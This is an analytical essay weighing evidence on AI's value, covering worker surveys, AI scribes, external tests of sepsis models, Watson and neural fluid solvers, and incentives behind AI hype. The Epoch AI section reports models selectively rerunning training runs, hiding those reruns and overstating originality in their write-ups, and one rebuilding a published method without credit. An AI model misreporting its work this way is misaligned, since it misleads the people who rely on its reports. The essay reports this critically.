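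All of these changes are too uncertain to be strong evidence. At most 19 students in the AI group answered, and the averages include some who completed only one of the two surveys. With 19 people, the average falls by 0.32 if six of them choose the next answer down. Confidence in using AI also fell, from 3.71 to 3.50, but the top answer had changed from "very confident" to "completely", which is harder to choose.

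Human reviewers rated proposals written with AI 0.04 points higher than the others (interval −0.31 to +0.40). The two sets of teams mostly worked on different research questions, so this is a weak test of whether AI improved the proposals. It does show that students can find AI helpful, perhaps because it makes the work easier, without producing work that reviewers clearly prefer.

### What technical workers report

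In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The respondents, who included software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, had an average of 12 years of programming experience.

In METR's survey, the median respondent to one question about AI's value estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR asked for all three figures in one sitting, so they don't show that anyone's opinion had changed. People may also lower their estimate of the past to make the present look like progress.

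The estimate for 2025 resembles what programmers believed at the time. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had cut their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but they had actually been slower. People who gave the 2025 estimate may therefore have accurately remembered a mistaken opinion.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that knowing about the earlier trial made their estimates more realistic. It also suggests that staff may have overcorrected, or that their work may offer fewer tasks on which AI helps a lot. Nobody measured what the staff or the other respondents produced, so there is no way to tell which group's estimates were more accurate.

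METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described AI doing things that METR doubted it could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. The last two had given too little information to judge.

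This is a good reason to distrust claims of tenfold gains, but it is weak evidence about the typical respondent, because seven exaggerated answers out of 349 hardly affect a median. If everyone exaggerated a little, the median would be too high, but checking the most extreme answers couldn't reveal that.

The survey also asked what people would give up to keep AI, and the median answer was equivalent to 29% of a month's salary for one month of access. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because METR used an AI model to estimate salaries from respondents' employers and locations. The question was also hypothetical, and an employee's willingness to pay is a poor guide to what AI is worth to the employer, who receives most of the benefit of faster work.

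### Doctors who felt faster

*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (Adler-Milstein, DeMasi and colleagues, 2026) compared what individual doctors believed with automatic records of what happened. The study covered 252 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, who had chosen to use an AI scribe. About three months after starting, 86.5% of them said the scribe had reduced the time they spent on documentation.

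As a group, the doctors were probably right. Among all 310 who had adopted the tool, average time on notes fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per hour of scheduled appointments. The tool may not have caused the whole drop, because there was no control group, and doctors without a scribe at the University of California, Los Angeles, became faster too. But doctors spent less time on notes in weeks when they used the scribe more, by about half a minute per scheduled hour for every additional 10% of visits. They used it in 59% of visits on average, so if the scribe caused that difference, it saved them about three minutes per scheduled hour.

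Adler-Milstein and colleagues found no statistically clear link between the time doctors felt they had saved and the savings measured in their records. A doctor whose records showed no change had a 31% chance of reporting a "significant" decrease, compared with 43% for a doctor who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour. That difference could easily be luck, but the interval around the 43% runs from 29% to 56%, so a moderate link is still possible.

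Most of the doctors in this study said that their documentation time had fallen, and on average it had. METR's developers believed that they were faster when they were slower, so Lobentanzer overstates the similarity when he describes this study as repeating the mismatch found among them. A hospital could reasonably take the doctors' answers as a sign that the scribe was helping, but it would be wrong to then ask the doctors who felt fastest to see more patients, since they may not have the time.

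In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, another study of a single medical group, most clinicians reported saving hours per week, while records showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes. The study treats these findings as different, but 13.6 minutes a day is 68 minutes over a five-day week, so "hours" is an exaggeration but not an enormous one. The comparison is also imprecise because the survey covered everyone, while the records covered only frequent users.

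As with METR's developers, the work of doctors using AI scribes may have seemed faster because it had become less tiring. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, one doctor said, "I don't know if it saved time, but it saved anxiety." All 16 comments about mental effort were positive, whereas 13 of the 45 comments about time were negative.

### Doubts about tools, metrics and managers

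Low ratings in a survey can come from workers who think the tool is bad, distrust how their employer measures it, or suspect the employer bought it for the wrong reasons. Interviews are a better way to tell these groups apart.

Murali Rani, Berntsson Svensson and Feldt (2025) interviewed ten software practitioners for *Bridging the Socio-Emotional Gap*, mostly about the tools themselves. They treated AI as an intellectual teammate but not a social one. They complained that it couldn't negotiate who should do what, adapt to the situation or keep up a working relationship over time, but they didn't much mind that it lacked emotions. Better tools could resolve these complaints, since they are about abilities.

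*The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (Cha, Wieczorek and Wong, 2026) draws on workshops and interviews with 15 people at companies in the United States, Canada and South Korea who design or research how software works for its users. Some complained about the tools. One described doing "a lot of hidden trials" before getting a relevant answer, and another had seen colleagues submit strategy documents containing invented links. They also objected to how their companies judged success. Several companies counted sign-ups or downloads, which show that people have tried a tool but not that their work has improved.

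That complaint extends beyond AI. In JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025), a survey of 24,534 developers by a company that makes programming software, 66% didn't believe or weren't sure that the metrics applied to them reflected their real contribution. The share who reject the metrics is smaller, since the 66% includes people who were unsure. Still, an employer that uses such a metric to claim a gain from AI will have trouble convincing many of its developers.

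Some of the doubts about management concerned its motives. One designer wondered whether adopting AI was "just checking a box" or helped in a measurable way. Another said that the business wanted AI to generate screen designs even though its results were "currently trash". The same designer had also said that AI made them "10 times better". A survey question about overall attitude to AI would not show that someone wants to use it for one job but not for another.

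Cha and colleagues gave participants scenarios to discuss, including one in which management orders staff to use AI. This scenario probably drew more complaints about managers than an open question would have. The study had 15 participants in mid-2025, so it is good evidence that these objections exist, but not of how common they are.

One product designer had automated so much of his work that he feared leadership would see him as replaceable, and he felt he was losing his core skills. Unlike someone who doubts the tool, he has more reason to worry the better it works. The increase in concern about jobs and skills in North Carolina may have a similar cause. A company that responds by showing such employees how capable AI has become will make the problem worse.

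### Trust in AI tools from 2023 to 2026

The longest-running evidence on developers' attitudes comes from the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools in their work rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Tech.co's *Survey* reports that the share with a favourable view of the tools fell from 77% to 72% and then 60% over the same period. Trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025.

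Different people answer the survey each year, so the series can't establish Tech.co's conclusion that developers trust AI less as they gain experience with it. If the first users were enthusiasts and more reluctant colleagues joined them later, perhaps because an employer insisted, the average opinion among users would fall without anyone losing trust. Our World in Data, which republishes the figures on use, points out that the respondents also aren't a random sample of developers.

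In a smaller Stack Overflow survey from early 2026, reported in *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly AI users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Experience may build trust, or people who distrust AI may use it less. The result does not support the idea that heavy use leads to disillusionment.

Stack Overflow reworded its question about AI use in 2026, which makes later years harder to compare with earlier ones. The new question covers AI agents as well as tools and asks about a person's whole role at work. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), an article by Ardan Labs, a company that trains programmers, describes growing confidence in some areas. Cawley's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* (2026), published the same month, reports increasing distrust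 of how AI may affect developers' jobs. These trends are compatible, since a developer can become more confident in AI's code and more worried about their job for the same reason.

General unhappiness at work may also affect the answers. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 33% of respondents to a job satisfaction question said they weren't happy at work, and 22% said they were. Stack Overflow links this unhappiness to rapid innovation and an uncertain market, but these figures alone can't show how much of it is due to AI.

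Low trust is also easy to overinterpret. A developer who doesn't trust AI's accuracy may simply check its code before using it, which is good practice. Distrust becomes a problem when checking takes longer than writing the code would have, or when people avoid AI on tasks where it would help.

### Who becomes disillusioned

Some of the Copilot users in North Carolina, who had little experience with the tool, were disillusioned because they expected it to help with more of their work than it did. But their intention to keep using it held steady. The expectation-confirmation model allows for this when a tool is less useful than people hoped but still useful.

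Workers are more likely to feel resigned when they have no choice about using AI tools. The designer whose employer wanted AI-generated screens asked whether to "just keep hammering it until some magic happens". That problem may disappear if the tool improves, but similar ones will arise if managers keep choosing tools without asking the people who use them.

Some experienced developers turned down paid work in METR's later experiment because they didn't want to do tasks without AI. Their refusal is more convincing than a hypothetical answer about giving up salary. People who have resigned themselves to a disappointing tool don't usually give up income to keep it, so that description fits many experienced developers badly.

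Developers can be critical of AI and still want to use it more. *Developer Perceptions and Adoption in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Looi, 2026) surveyed 147 developers in late 2025 and sorted them by their answers into "Enthusiasts", "Pragmatists" and "Cautious". Pragmatists rated AI's effect on code quality at 3.40 out of 5, below even the Cautious group's 3.66. Yet their intention to use AI more was as strong as the Enthusiasts' (4.51 against 4.49). The developers were surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether the Pragmatists had ever been more enthusiastic.

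These surveys probably miss some of the most disillusioned people, because someone who tried an AI tool and gave up on it has little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. Looi recruited through his own email and social media contacts, and few of the people METR emailed took part in its survey. In North Carolina, 42 of the 175 employees didn't complete the second survey. Their first answers were similar to everyone else's, but nobody knows what they thought of Copilot after eight weeks. Companies can check their software records for people who have a licence but no longer open the tool, and ask them why they stopped.

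## Independent tests of claims in medicine and science

A nurse who sees a few dozen patients a week can say whether an AI tool makes the day easier, but can't tell how accurately it predicts a rare illness. The best evidence for claims about accuracy is external validation, in which people other than the makers test a model on new data. Performance often drops in these tests, even when the makers reported their own results honestly.

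### Why a correct result may not hold elsewhere

Developers usually train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. Data leakage occurs when the model gets information, in training or in the test, that it wouldn't have in real use. Suppose a model diagnoses 70% of new patients correctly. In a test on 1,000 scans, 200 come from patients whose other scans were in the training data, and the model gets all of those right because it has memorised the patients. Its score is:

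0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%

The 76% is a correct result for that test, but the next hospital will get 70%.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) cites a study by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that compiled evidence of problems in 294 papers from 17 scientific fields. Leakage was among the common problems. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a reproducibility crisis in science that uses machine learning, but their count doesn't measure what share of all papers has these problems.

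A weak baseline makes a new method look good by comparing it with a poor alternative. A program that takes half as long as a slow one may be no faster than the program someone already has. Selective reporting means publishing the results that worked and leaving out the rest. Like the optimizer's curse, it exaggerates gains because the best of many results is usually partly luck.

A model can also fail at another hospital without anyone having made a mistake, because that hospital may have older patients, order blood tests later or follow different treatment guidelines.

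### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model to warn hospital staff about it, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

Researchers usually judge such models by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

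Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Lobentanzer contrasts this with an external validation on 38,455 hospitalisations, which measured 0.63. At the score that triggered an alert, the model found only a third of the patients with sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for external tests of this version, so Epic's claim was about right at some hospitals but much too high at others.

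*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that one cause was the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor, which is a form of leakage. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model that raises its score after the order can look accurate without adding to what they know. Epic had also tested the model against labels that weren't based on clinical criteria.

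In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients' records. Epic's own tests gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues measured 0.82 to 0.92 in 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems, where the first version scored 0.65 to 0.84. This time, the results supported Epic's claim. They are more convincing because Wong was also the first author of an unfavourable study of the first version.

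Wong and colleagues also tested the new model using only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or the usual sepsis tests, to check that its scores didn't just reflect doctors' suspicions. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

Even so, most of the model's alerts are false alarms, because sepsis is rare. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 visits in the analysis involved sepsis. If the hospital sets the threshold to catch 60% of these, the model flags 25 of them. It also flags 17% of the other 959 visits, which is another 163. The share of flagged patients who have sepsis is therefore:

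25 ÷ (25 + 163) = 13%

At the other three health systems, the share was 20% to 26%. A hospital could catch more cases by lowering the threshold, but this would cause even more false alarms.

The model also misses some cases before it can score them. In a patient's first hour, it gives no reliable score until a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then, and at Michigan these made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it catches about 42% of the total.

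Wong and colleagues didn't test whether the alerts save lives. The disappointing results are out of date for the second version of Epic's model, but still relevant to hospitals using the first. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, since withdrawn, suggested treatments for cancer patients. IBM publicly claimed that its suggestions matched those of a panel of doctors in up to 96% of lung cancer cases, while a later Korean study found 48.9% agreement for colon cancer. Lobentanzer presents this as another case of outsiders failing to reproduce a maker's results, but the two figures aren't directly comparable.

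Doctors' agreement with Watson varied by type of cancer, even within India. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports that a panel there agreed with Watson on 96.4% of lung cancer cases but only 81.0% of colon cancer cases.

The definition of agreement matters at least as much. Watson sorted treatments into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended". The 48.9% counts only "Recommended" treatments as agreement, and the figure rises to 65.8% if "For consideration" counts as well. Another Korean study, *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019), found a larger difference. Watson recommended the doctors' choice for 46.4% of 69 patients, but listed it in one of the top two categories for 87.0%.

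Results also differed between hospitals in the same country. In China, *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports 66.9% agreement, while *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% at a hospital in Shanghai.

Some of the disagreement in Korea came from differences in treatment preferences and insurance coverage rather than medical knowledge. IBM had trained Watson on cases and preferences from an American cancer centre. For some patients with advanced rectal cancer, Watson and the Korean doctors both favoured the drug regorafenib, but patients received something else because it was expensive and the national insurance didn't cover it. The doctors' choices matched American guidelines in 97.1% of cases, so they and Watson were mostly ranking acceptable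 treatments differently.

Agreement is also a poor measure of value. When Watson and the doctors disagreed, these studies couldn't show which was right. If they had always agreed, Watson might have saved the doctors time, but it would never have improved a treatment.

### Neural networks and fluid equations

Physicists and engineers use partial differential equations to calculate how fluids such as air and water move. A standard program, called a solver, divides space into a grid and calculates the flow in small time steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. With many solvers, halving the number of grid points in each of two directions also allows half as many time steps, so the calculation runs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times faster.

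Many researchers have trained neural networks to do the same job. They often generate the training data with a very accurate solver, then report how much faster the network is than that solver. If the network is less accurate, the comparison is unfair, because the solver would also be faster, possibly many times faster, on a coarser grid that gave less accurate results.

McGreivy and Hakim set two conditions for a fair comparison between a neural network and a standard solver. The two must be equally accurate or take equally long, and the solver must be efficient for the problem. They found 76 papers up to April 2023 that claimed to beat a standard method on fluid-related equations. Of these, 60 (79%) failed at least one condition, 14 met both and two were doubtful. McGreivy and Hakim generally gave papers the benefit of the doubt, so the true number that failed may be higher.

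They then repeated the comparisons from ten papers with better baselines, and the standard method won in seven. One network had been reported as 12 times faster than the standard method, but was 35 to 500 times slower against the better baseline. For two others, the speedup fell from about 1,000 times to 7 times, which is still very useful. All ten papers were among the 60 with weak baselines, and most were prominent papers on fairly simple problems, so the result does not imply that 70% of the field's claims are false.

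McGreivy and Hakim also tested for selective reporting by looking at physics-informed neural networks, a popular type of network already known to be slower than standard solvers at this kind of problem. If researchers reported speed regardless of the result, papers on these networks would mention it about as often as other papers do. But only 5 of 60 such papers (8%) compared speed or computing requirements in the abstract, against 61 of the 76 papers (80%) that claimed an advantage. Only seven of the 60 made the comparison anywhere in the paper, though some may have had aims other than speed. Someone who read only the published speed comparisons would therefore think that neural networks are nearly always faster.

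These papers study specialised networks, so they are weak evidence about today's general AI models. But researchers can just as easily test newer systems against weak baselines.

### The materials paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024, a doctoral student at MIT posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper about an AI tool at a company with more than 1,000 researchers. The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* reports that the paper claimed teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and created 17% more product innovations.

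The paper seemed to provide evidence missing from most studies of AI at work, because it covered a real company and followed the gain from new ideas to finished products. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, two leading MIT economists praised it, and the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited it. No journal had published it yet.

MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (May 2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn but, citing student privacy, didn't disclose the outcome of its internal review. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who were thanked in the paper, had raised concerns with MIT and said that nobody should rely on the paper's findings.

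Given MIT's statement, the paper is not evidence for or against the usefulness of AI in materials research, and any forecast that used the 44% needs another source. Readers had no practical way to repeat a study inside an unnamed company, whereas they could check the fluid research papers with weak baselines by running a better solver.

### Can AI models invent a training method?

By 2026, AI models were writing up their own research, and their claims needed checking too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). That method, SDPO, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Neither had seen the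 SDPO paper.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and when Epoch compared results after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. McGreivy and Hakim made the same correction for fluid solvers. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models claimed more than this in their write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, so luck made their methods look better. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were.

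Epoch then tried newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from, but it still didn't match the original. Epoch recognised this as leakage. A company that gave an AI model a similar task might have mistaken the result for a discovery.

The test covers a single problem, and it sets a high standard. People published SDPO because it worked, and many human ideas don't, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 15% doesn't mean it is 15% as good as a typical researcher. The test is stronger evidence about the write-ups. Anyone who uses these models for research has to set aside time to check their claims, which reduces the time saved.

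Epoch has also tested six newer models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for an employee. A model can fall short of that standard and still be a very useful assistant.

### Where checking is cheap and decisive

AI has had much more success in mathematics. Fable 5 solved 88% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. An earlier Anthropic model had scored below 10% at the start of 2026.

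AI has also produced new mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers to solve. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

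Selective reporting can't make a proof like this wrong. If a company tries 1,000 open problems and solves one, the proof is as sound as if it had tried only that problem, whereas if it announces the best of 1,000 changes to a training method, the gain may be pure luck. A mathematician who wants to know whether AI will solve a particular problem still needs to know how many attempts failed. People also have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they care about.

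Protein design shows how a decisive test can make even a low success rate useful. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design new proteins, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News. If each design has an independent 11% chance, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds:

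1 − 0.89^20 = 0.90

Binding is only an early step towards a medicine, but the laboratory can throw away the designs that fail, and one good design may be enough. The sepsis model at Michigan was right about a similar share of the patients it flagged. However, its false alarms take up clinicians' time, and finding one patient with sepsis doesn't help the others.

AI systems can also improve their own work more easily when results are easy to check, which is why the script in METR's pilot suited them so well. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* describes an AI system that improved a piece of code for graphics processors by more than 15% over the best human version. The experts who had set the task called the result "legit". *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise distinguishes the easily verified tasks on which agents have made progress from the more open-ended work that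 makes up much of research.

Fable 5's results fit this pattern. In a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, it closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, according to Build Fast with AI's *Fable 5 Closed 82% of the AI Research Gap* (2026). But people had been working on that record in public for months, so Fable 5 may have learned some of their methods in training. Its method brought no improvement on Epoch's task, which also had a numerical score, so having a result to measure doesn't guarantee progress.

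The score must also be precise enough to distinguish an improvement from luck. Ren (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied seven methods that let AI agents improve themselves by proposing changes to their own instructions or memory and keeping those that score higher. Some of the changes helped, but the methods did no better than chance at telling them from harmful ones. Papers comparing such methods typically reported margins of a few percentage points, less than the difference between two runs of the same method. Many published rankings may therefore reflect luck.

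How easily a claim can be checked doesn't fully explain whether it holds up. Anyone with the right expertise could have compared the neural networks with a better solver at modest cost, yet most of the papers used a weak one. Epic's claim for its second sepsis model held up even though checking it was slow and expensive. The first large test at several health systems came more than three years after the model's release. Who chooses the test also helps explain the results, since the fluid researchers chose their own baselines, while someone who submits a proof to Lean can't change the rules.

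McGreivy and Hakim recommend that funders pay scientists in each field to set problems for AI researchers, with a clear way to verify the answers. Hospitals can similarly test a prediction model before relying on it by running it in the background, without showing staff the alerts, and comparing its scores with what happened to the patients. If they decide beforehand how many cases the model must catch and how many false alarms they will accept, neither the vendor nor the model's supporters in the hospital can later switch to a measure that makes it look better.

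## Documents and interviews on why over-promising persists

A test agreed in advance makes exaggeration less rewarding, because the buyer will find out. Without one, the person who makes a promise about AI often benefits before anyone can check it, and someone else bears the loss if it fails. Company filings, legal cases and interviews can show that this incentive to exaggerate exists and that some people act on it, but they rarely show how common this is.

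| Party | Gain from promising a lot | Risk in reporting a small result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | Sales and investment | Losing customers | Documented for a few firms that lied |
| Investors | A higher price for their shares | A loss on those shares | Plausible |
| Boards and chief executives | A strategy to show shareholders | Questions about money they approved | Reported by people close to them |
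| Middle managers | Budget and staff | Losing the project or their job | Plausible |
| Industry analysts | Attention and clients | Little, for broad predictions | Observed at one firm |
| Consultancies | Projects | Little, because poor results also bring work | Described by a consultancy's own head |
| Journalists and critics | An audience | A smaller audience | Plausible |
| Researchers | Grants and publications | Trouble getting published | Selective reporting documented, motive plausible |

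### Vendors and investors

Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document the company filed before offering shares to the public. It will need far more revenue to pay for this, so it has a strong reason to want businesses to expect a lot from AI. The commentary also reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so it isn't desperate.

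Competition can push even a reluctant vendor to exaggerate. Suppose two vendors sell tools that would each save a customer 10%. One promises 10% and the other 25%. If the customer can't test the tools, the second vendor gets the contract, and the first will be tempted to promise more next time. In *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, Velikodny (2026) also blames competitive pressure for companies' false claims about AI. The argument is sensible but doesn't measure how much exaggeration competition causes.

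Vendors that depend on repeat business also have a reason to be honest. OpenAI and Anthropic charge business customers by usage, so a disappointed customer can cut its spending quickly. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes one chief executive who calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". But an AI consultant told Axios that a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. If the story is accurate, a vendor can earn a great deal before a customer checks what it got for its money.

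Mark Ma (2026) reports in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* that announcements of AI investment don't consistently raise a company's share price, though people often assume they do. Managers may still make these announcements in the hope of raising the price.

### AI washing

The clearest evidence of deliberate exaggeration comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2024), the SEC uses the term "AI washing" for attracting investors by exaggerating or misrepresenting the use of AI.

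In March 2024, the SEC settled its first such cases, against two investment advisers. One of them, Delphia, claimed to use AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. It had collected data for this purpose but never applied AI to it. PLANADVISER, a trade publication, reports that SEC examiners identified the problem in 2021, but Delphia didn't adequately correct its statements until 2023. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty.

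The other adviser, Global Predictions, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". The SEC found these claims false and misleading. The company paid $175,000, which also covered violations unrelated to AI.

These penalties are small. Delphia's misleading statements continued for four years, so its penalty comes to about $56,000 a year. If a firm thought it had a one-in-ten chance of paying $225,000, the expected penalty would be:

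0.10 × $225,000 = $22,500

Lying would then pay, on average, if it brought in more than $22,500, not counting legal fees, lost clients and the risk to individuals. In a later case over claims about automated trading, the SEC also charged a chief executive and a board member.

It is unclear whether the risk of getting caught is rising. SEC enforcement actions of all kinds fell to 348 in the year to September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), which adds that the agency's leaders don't judge success by the number of cases. But EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that the agency is now examining what AI companies tell investors.

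AI washing explains only a small part of the gap between promised and measured value. Delphia lied about whether it used AI, which an examiner can check. A vendor who says a working tool will save 30% next year is making a forecast, and a regulator would find it much harder to prove that the vendor didn't believe it.

### How industry analysts sell expectations

Buyers who can't test a product often pay somebody else to judge it. Industry analysts, such as those at Gartner, sell forecasts about technologies and ratings of the companies that make them. Pollock and Williams, in *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, describe a $6 billion industry of several hundred firms.

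Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, call analyst firms "promissory organisations" because their business is producing claims about the future, and those claims help shape the markets they describe. Pollock and Williams found that analysts have to answer for some kinds of claim much more than others.

Analysts define product categories, and a vendor that doesn't fit one can lose business. An English council choosing software to manage its dealings with residents preferred a little-known vendor. It consulted Gartner, whose analysts hadn't heard of the vendor and advised against it. The vendor replied that Gartner had no category for its product. Another Gartner analyst later met the vendor and was impressed, but the council still dropped the vendor. Some of the council's staff already had doubts, so Gartner's advice may not have been decisive.

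Analysts also rank vendors. The best-known ranking is Gartner's Magic Quadrant, a chart that rates each vendor's "completeness of vision" and "ability to execute". Vendors contest these rankings fiercely because customers rely on them, so Gartner has to defend them. One analyst said up to 17 colleagues might review a controversial publication. Scoring vision could encourage vendors to announce ambitious plans, but Pollock and Williams didn't test this.

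Broad predictions get much less scrutiny. At a conference, a Gartner analyst reviewed some old ones, including a 1996 prediction that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. Few people in the audience of more than 200 thought this had happened. The analyst joked about the failures, pointed out what had partly come true and moved on. Pollock and Williams concluded that getting such predictions wrong seemed to matter little. If that is generally true, forecasters risk the least on the predictions that are hardest to check.

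That conclusion relies heavily on one talk, and the researchers admit that luck partly determined what they observed. Their later book, *After Hype*, draws on more evidence. According to its *Appendix Research Design and Methods*, they conducted over 140 interviews and spent about 800 hours observing events run by a professional body for people who manage vendors' relations with analysts. Pollock also joined the body's board, which gave him unusual access but also close ties to the people he was studying.

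Analysts' assessments are often critical and don't simply repeat what vendors tell them. Gartner, for example, published one of the lowest estimates of how many organisations achieve the savings they want from AI. A firm that sells advice needs clients to be uncertain, and clients can become uncertain after hearing great promises about AI or after being greatly disappointed by it.

### People who profit from both success and failure

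Consultancies are in a similar position. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), Rob Hornby, who jointly runs AlixPartners, said the firm was getting an influx of business from companies trying to work out what to do with AI. He called the need for change "a massive creator of demand". A consultancy can therefore sell a strategy while hopes are high, then sell help with fixing the problems when results are poor. This may be why consultants speak openly about disappointment. In The Information's *Businesses Still Don’t See AI Returns, Consulting Exec Says*, an executive at EY says clients still aren't seeing substantial gains, but none has asked to spend less.

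In *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, Hamel and Zanini (2026) argue that bold claims about AI come from people with money or reputations at stake, while researchers with no stake reach more cautious conclusions. Their own essay shows that motive is a poor test of truth. In July 2026, they argued that language models struggled with long chains of reasoning and that training was reaching its limits, but three months later OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Their claim that firms have seen small gains is better supported, because they cite measurements.

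Critics can exaggerate too. In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts sellers' claims about how powerful a technology is and turns them into warnings. In 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs, a forecast that alarms workers but appeals to employers who want to cut costs.

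Vinsel's charge is a good reason to hold critics and sellers to the same standard of evidence. It doesn't show that a particular warning is wrong, because a technology can be as powerful as its sellers claim. Critics can also win an audience by exaggerating that AI is useless.

Several journalists misreported Gartner's figure. A wish for more readers is a plausible explanation, since dramatic figures attract them, but the journalists may simply have misread the figure.

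The evidence about researchers is somewhat better. Pollock and Williams cite the innovation scholars Geels and Smit, who argue that early promises are high because they have to attract sponsors, not out of ignorance. The papers on neural networks for fluid equations fit this argument, since researchers mostly reported speed when it favoured their method. That pattern is well documented, but it can't show whether the researchers wanted funding, wanted to publish or believed their own claims.

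### Pressure from boards and executives

Managers may have to promise a lot from AI because their superiors already have. Peck reports that at a private dinner for HR executives in 2026, one guest described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what value the spending had created. Whoever approved such a bill has a reason to say the benefits will come.

Peck also reports that boards are pressing chief executives to get results from their spending on AI. Jeff Christian, who runs an executive recruiting firm, said that some companies were replacing 20% to 30% of their senior leaders because those leaders couldn't "make the jump into AI". Recruiters earn money when companies replace executives, and Christian didn't say how many companies were doing this, so his account is evidence that it happens but not that it is common. It is plausible that executives who fear for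 their jobs choose the most flattering figures, but his account doesn't show that they do.

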